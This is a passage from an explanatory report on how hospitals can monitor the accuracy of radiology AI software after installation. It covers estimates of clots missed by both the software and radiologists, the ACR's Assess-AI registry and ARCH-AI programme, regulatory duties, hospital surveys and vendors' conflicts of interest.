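Emory's figures give an idea of how many such cases there could be. Radiologists reported 433 clots that the software had not flagged. If they overlooked a share *m* of all the clots without a flag, the number that both missed is:

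433 × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

Nobody knows whether *m* is closer to 5% or 20%. At 5%, there would be about 23 missed clots among the 27,163 scans that had neither a flag nor a report of a clot. At 20%, which is close to the lower figure for radiologists misled by a wrong AI result in the chest X-ray experiment, there would be about 108, and the software's true sensitivity would be about 84% instead of 87%.

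A hospital can check directly for clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed by having a second radiologist re-read a random sample of the scans both called negative. This is slow because the second radiologist would find only about one clot per 250 scans if there were 108 hidden clots, and about one per 1,200 if there were 23. By the 3/*n* rule, the hospital would need to re-read 3,000 scans without finding a miss to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

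A more efficient method is to search for patients who were diagnosed with a condition soon after a scan was negative for it. In Emory's study of clots on scans done for other reasons, the AI flagged no clot and the radiologist reported none on the first scans of 1,127 patients who then had a dedicated pulmonary embolism scan within 30 days. If the later scan shows a clot, a radiologist can look at the first one again. The clot may have formed in between, so the later scan alone doesn't prove a miss. This search also doesn't produce a reliable miss rate, since most patients never have a second scan and those who do are sicker.

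Other AI models could help choose which scans to re-read. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran a group of independent models alongside a commercial bleeding detector on 2,919 head CTs. The models estimate how reliable each of the detector's results is without using the radiologist's report or the detector's internal data. They could therefore flag a suspicious scan even when the detector's result matches the radiologist's. But if they were trained on scans similar to those used to train the detector, they may miss the same small bleeds.

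### The American registry

The most developed scheme for pooling results is Assess-AI, introduced in *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* (2024). Hospitals send it the software's results, the radiologists' reports with names removed, and details of the scans and patients. A commercial language model extracts the findings from the reports, and the registry calculates how often they match the software's results.

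ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls these findings "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models can invent things and sound too confident. Its sample instruction allows only two answers, positive or negative, on whether the radiologist reported a brain bleed, so there is no option for the ambiguous reports that Flanders and colleagues found. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus $500 for organisations new to ACR's registries. Even a small hospital could probably afford the fees, but it would also need staff time.

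*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a hospital might use the registry. If agreement drops after a scanner upgrade, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version to see whether the drop is confined to that machine. They can then review the disagreements on a local system that shows the scan, the report and the AI result together. Two of the three authors work for ACR.

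The registry covers brain bleeding, PE, LVO and nine other uses, such as neck fractures and free air in the abdomen, so it will only partly cover products that check for dozens of findings. Participation seems to have started slowly. An undated Radiology Business article, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, reports that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining. A national average based on four systems would be a weak benchmark, though the number has presumably grown.

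ACR's other programme, ARCH-AI, recognises organisations that attest to good practice, including having a group that oversees AI, a list of products in use, local testing and monitoring. According to the same article, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. Contributing to the Assess-AI registry is one of the criteria, yet far more health systems had joined ARCH-AI than were sending data to Assess-AI. ARCH-AI recognition is therefore weak evidence that a hospital knows how accurate its software is.

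### Few duties and poor statistics

None of this is compulsory. ACR states that its practice parameter is not a legal standard of care, and ARCH-AI is voluntary. The US duty to report deaths and serious injuries doesn't require monitoring either, since it begins only when someone suspects that the device was involved.

The European Society of Radiology helped write the five-society statement by Brady and colleagues, which warns that an AI tool's error rates in a hospital may differ substantially from those in its original tests, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The statement advises buyers to ask how often errors occur and how easily staff could detect and correct them. The EU's device rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act's duties for hospitals that use high-risk medical AI are not yet in force.

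Surveys give only a rough idea of how many hospitals check their software. In 2024, 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains*. A study of 2023 data found 61% and 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*. The two sets of figures may be based on different definitions of evaluation, so the gap doesn't show that practice improved that much in a year.

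Both surveys also cover predictive models in general, such as those that estimate which inpatients will get worse. MedTech Dive notes that the earlier study did not show how many of the models were medical devices. An evaluation before launch would also count, even if nobody checked the software again. Fang and colleagues state that AI tools in radiology commonly go unmonitored after installation, but give no percentage.

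### When the vendor holds the data

A hospital that doesn't monitor its software may assume the vendor does. Flanders and colleagues write that some vendors don't monitor performance at individual hospitals, and that those that do never have complete data. A vendor can easily count its software's flags, but it needs the radiologists' reports to know which flags were correct.

The vendor also has an interest in the result, because it could lose the contract if the result is poor. Without falsifying anything, it can improve the figures by leaving out failed analyses, excluding poor-quality scans or choosing a favourable period, and each choice may be defensible. In Poitiers, sensitivity could change from about 81% to 89% depending only on how missing results were treated.

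Even independent researchers may depend on the vendor for data. Aidoc supplied the software's results for the Emory study. Mansuri and colleagues state that the results were identical to the flags radiologists saw and that Aidoc had no part in the analysis.

A hospital can reduce this dependence by keeping its own record of each scan's result, the time, the software version and how the clinician used the result, as Kadoury and colleagues do. The record should also include scans that never produced a result. Hospitals should still share their findings with vendors, because a company with hundreds of customers may be the first to notice that an update is causing problems everywhere. Some companies that sell platforms for several AI products are starting to connect hospitals to outside monitoring. Blackford, for example, has announced a link to Assess-AI.

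The American College of Radiology (ACR) is more independent than a vendor, but it represents radiologists, and its registry judges the software against their reports. Unless someone reviews the scan, the registry counts a disagreement as a software error even when the software correctly flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed.
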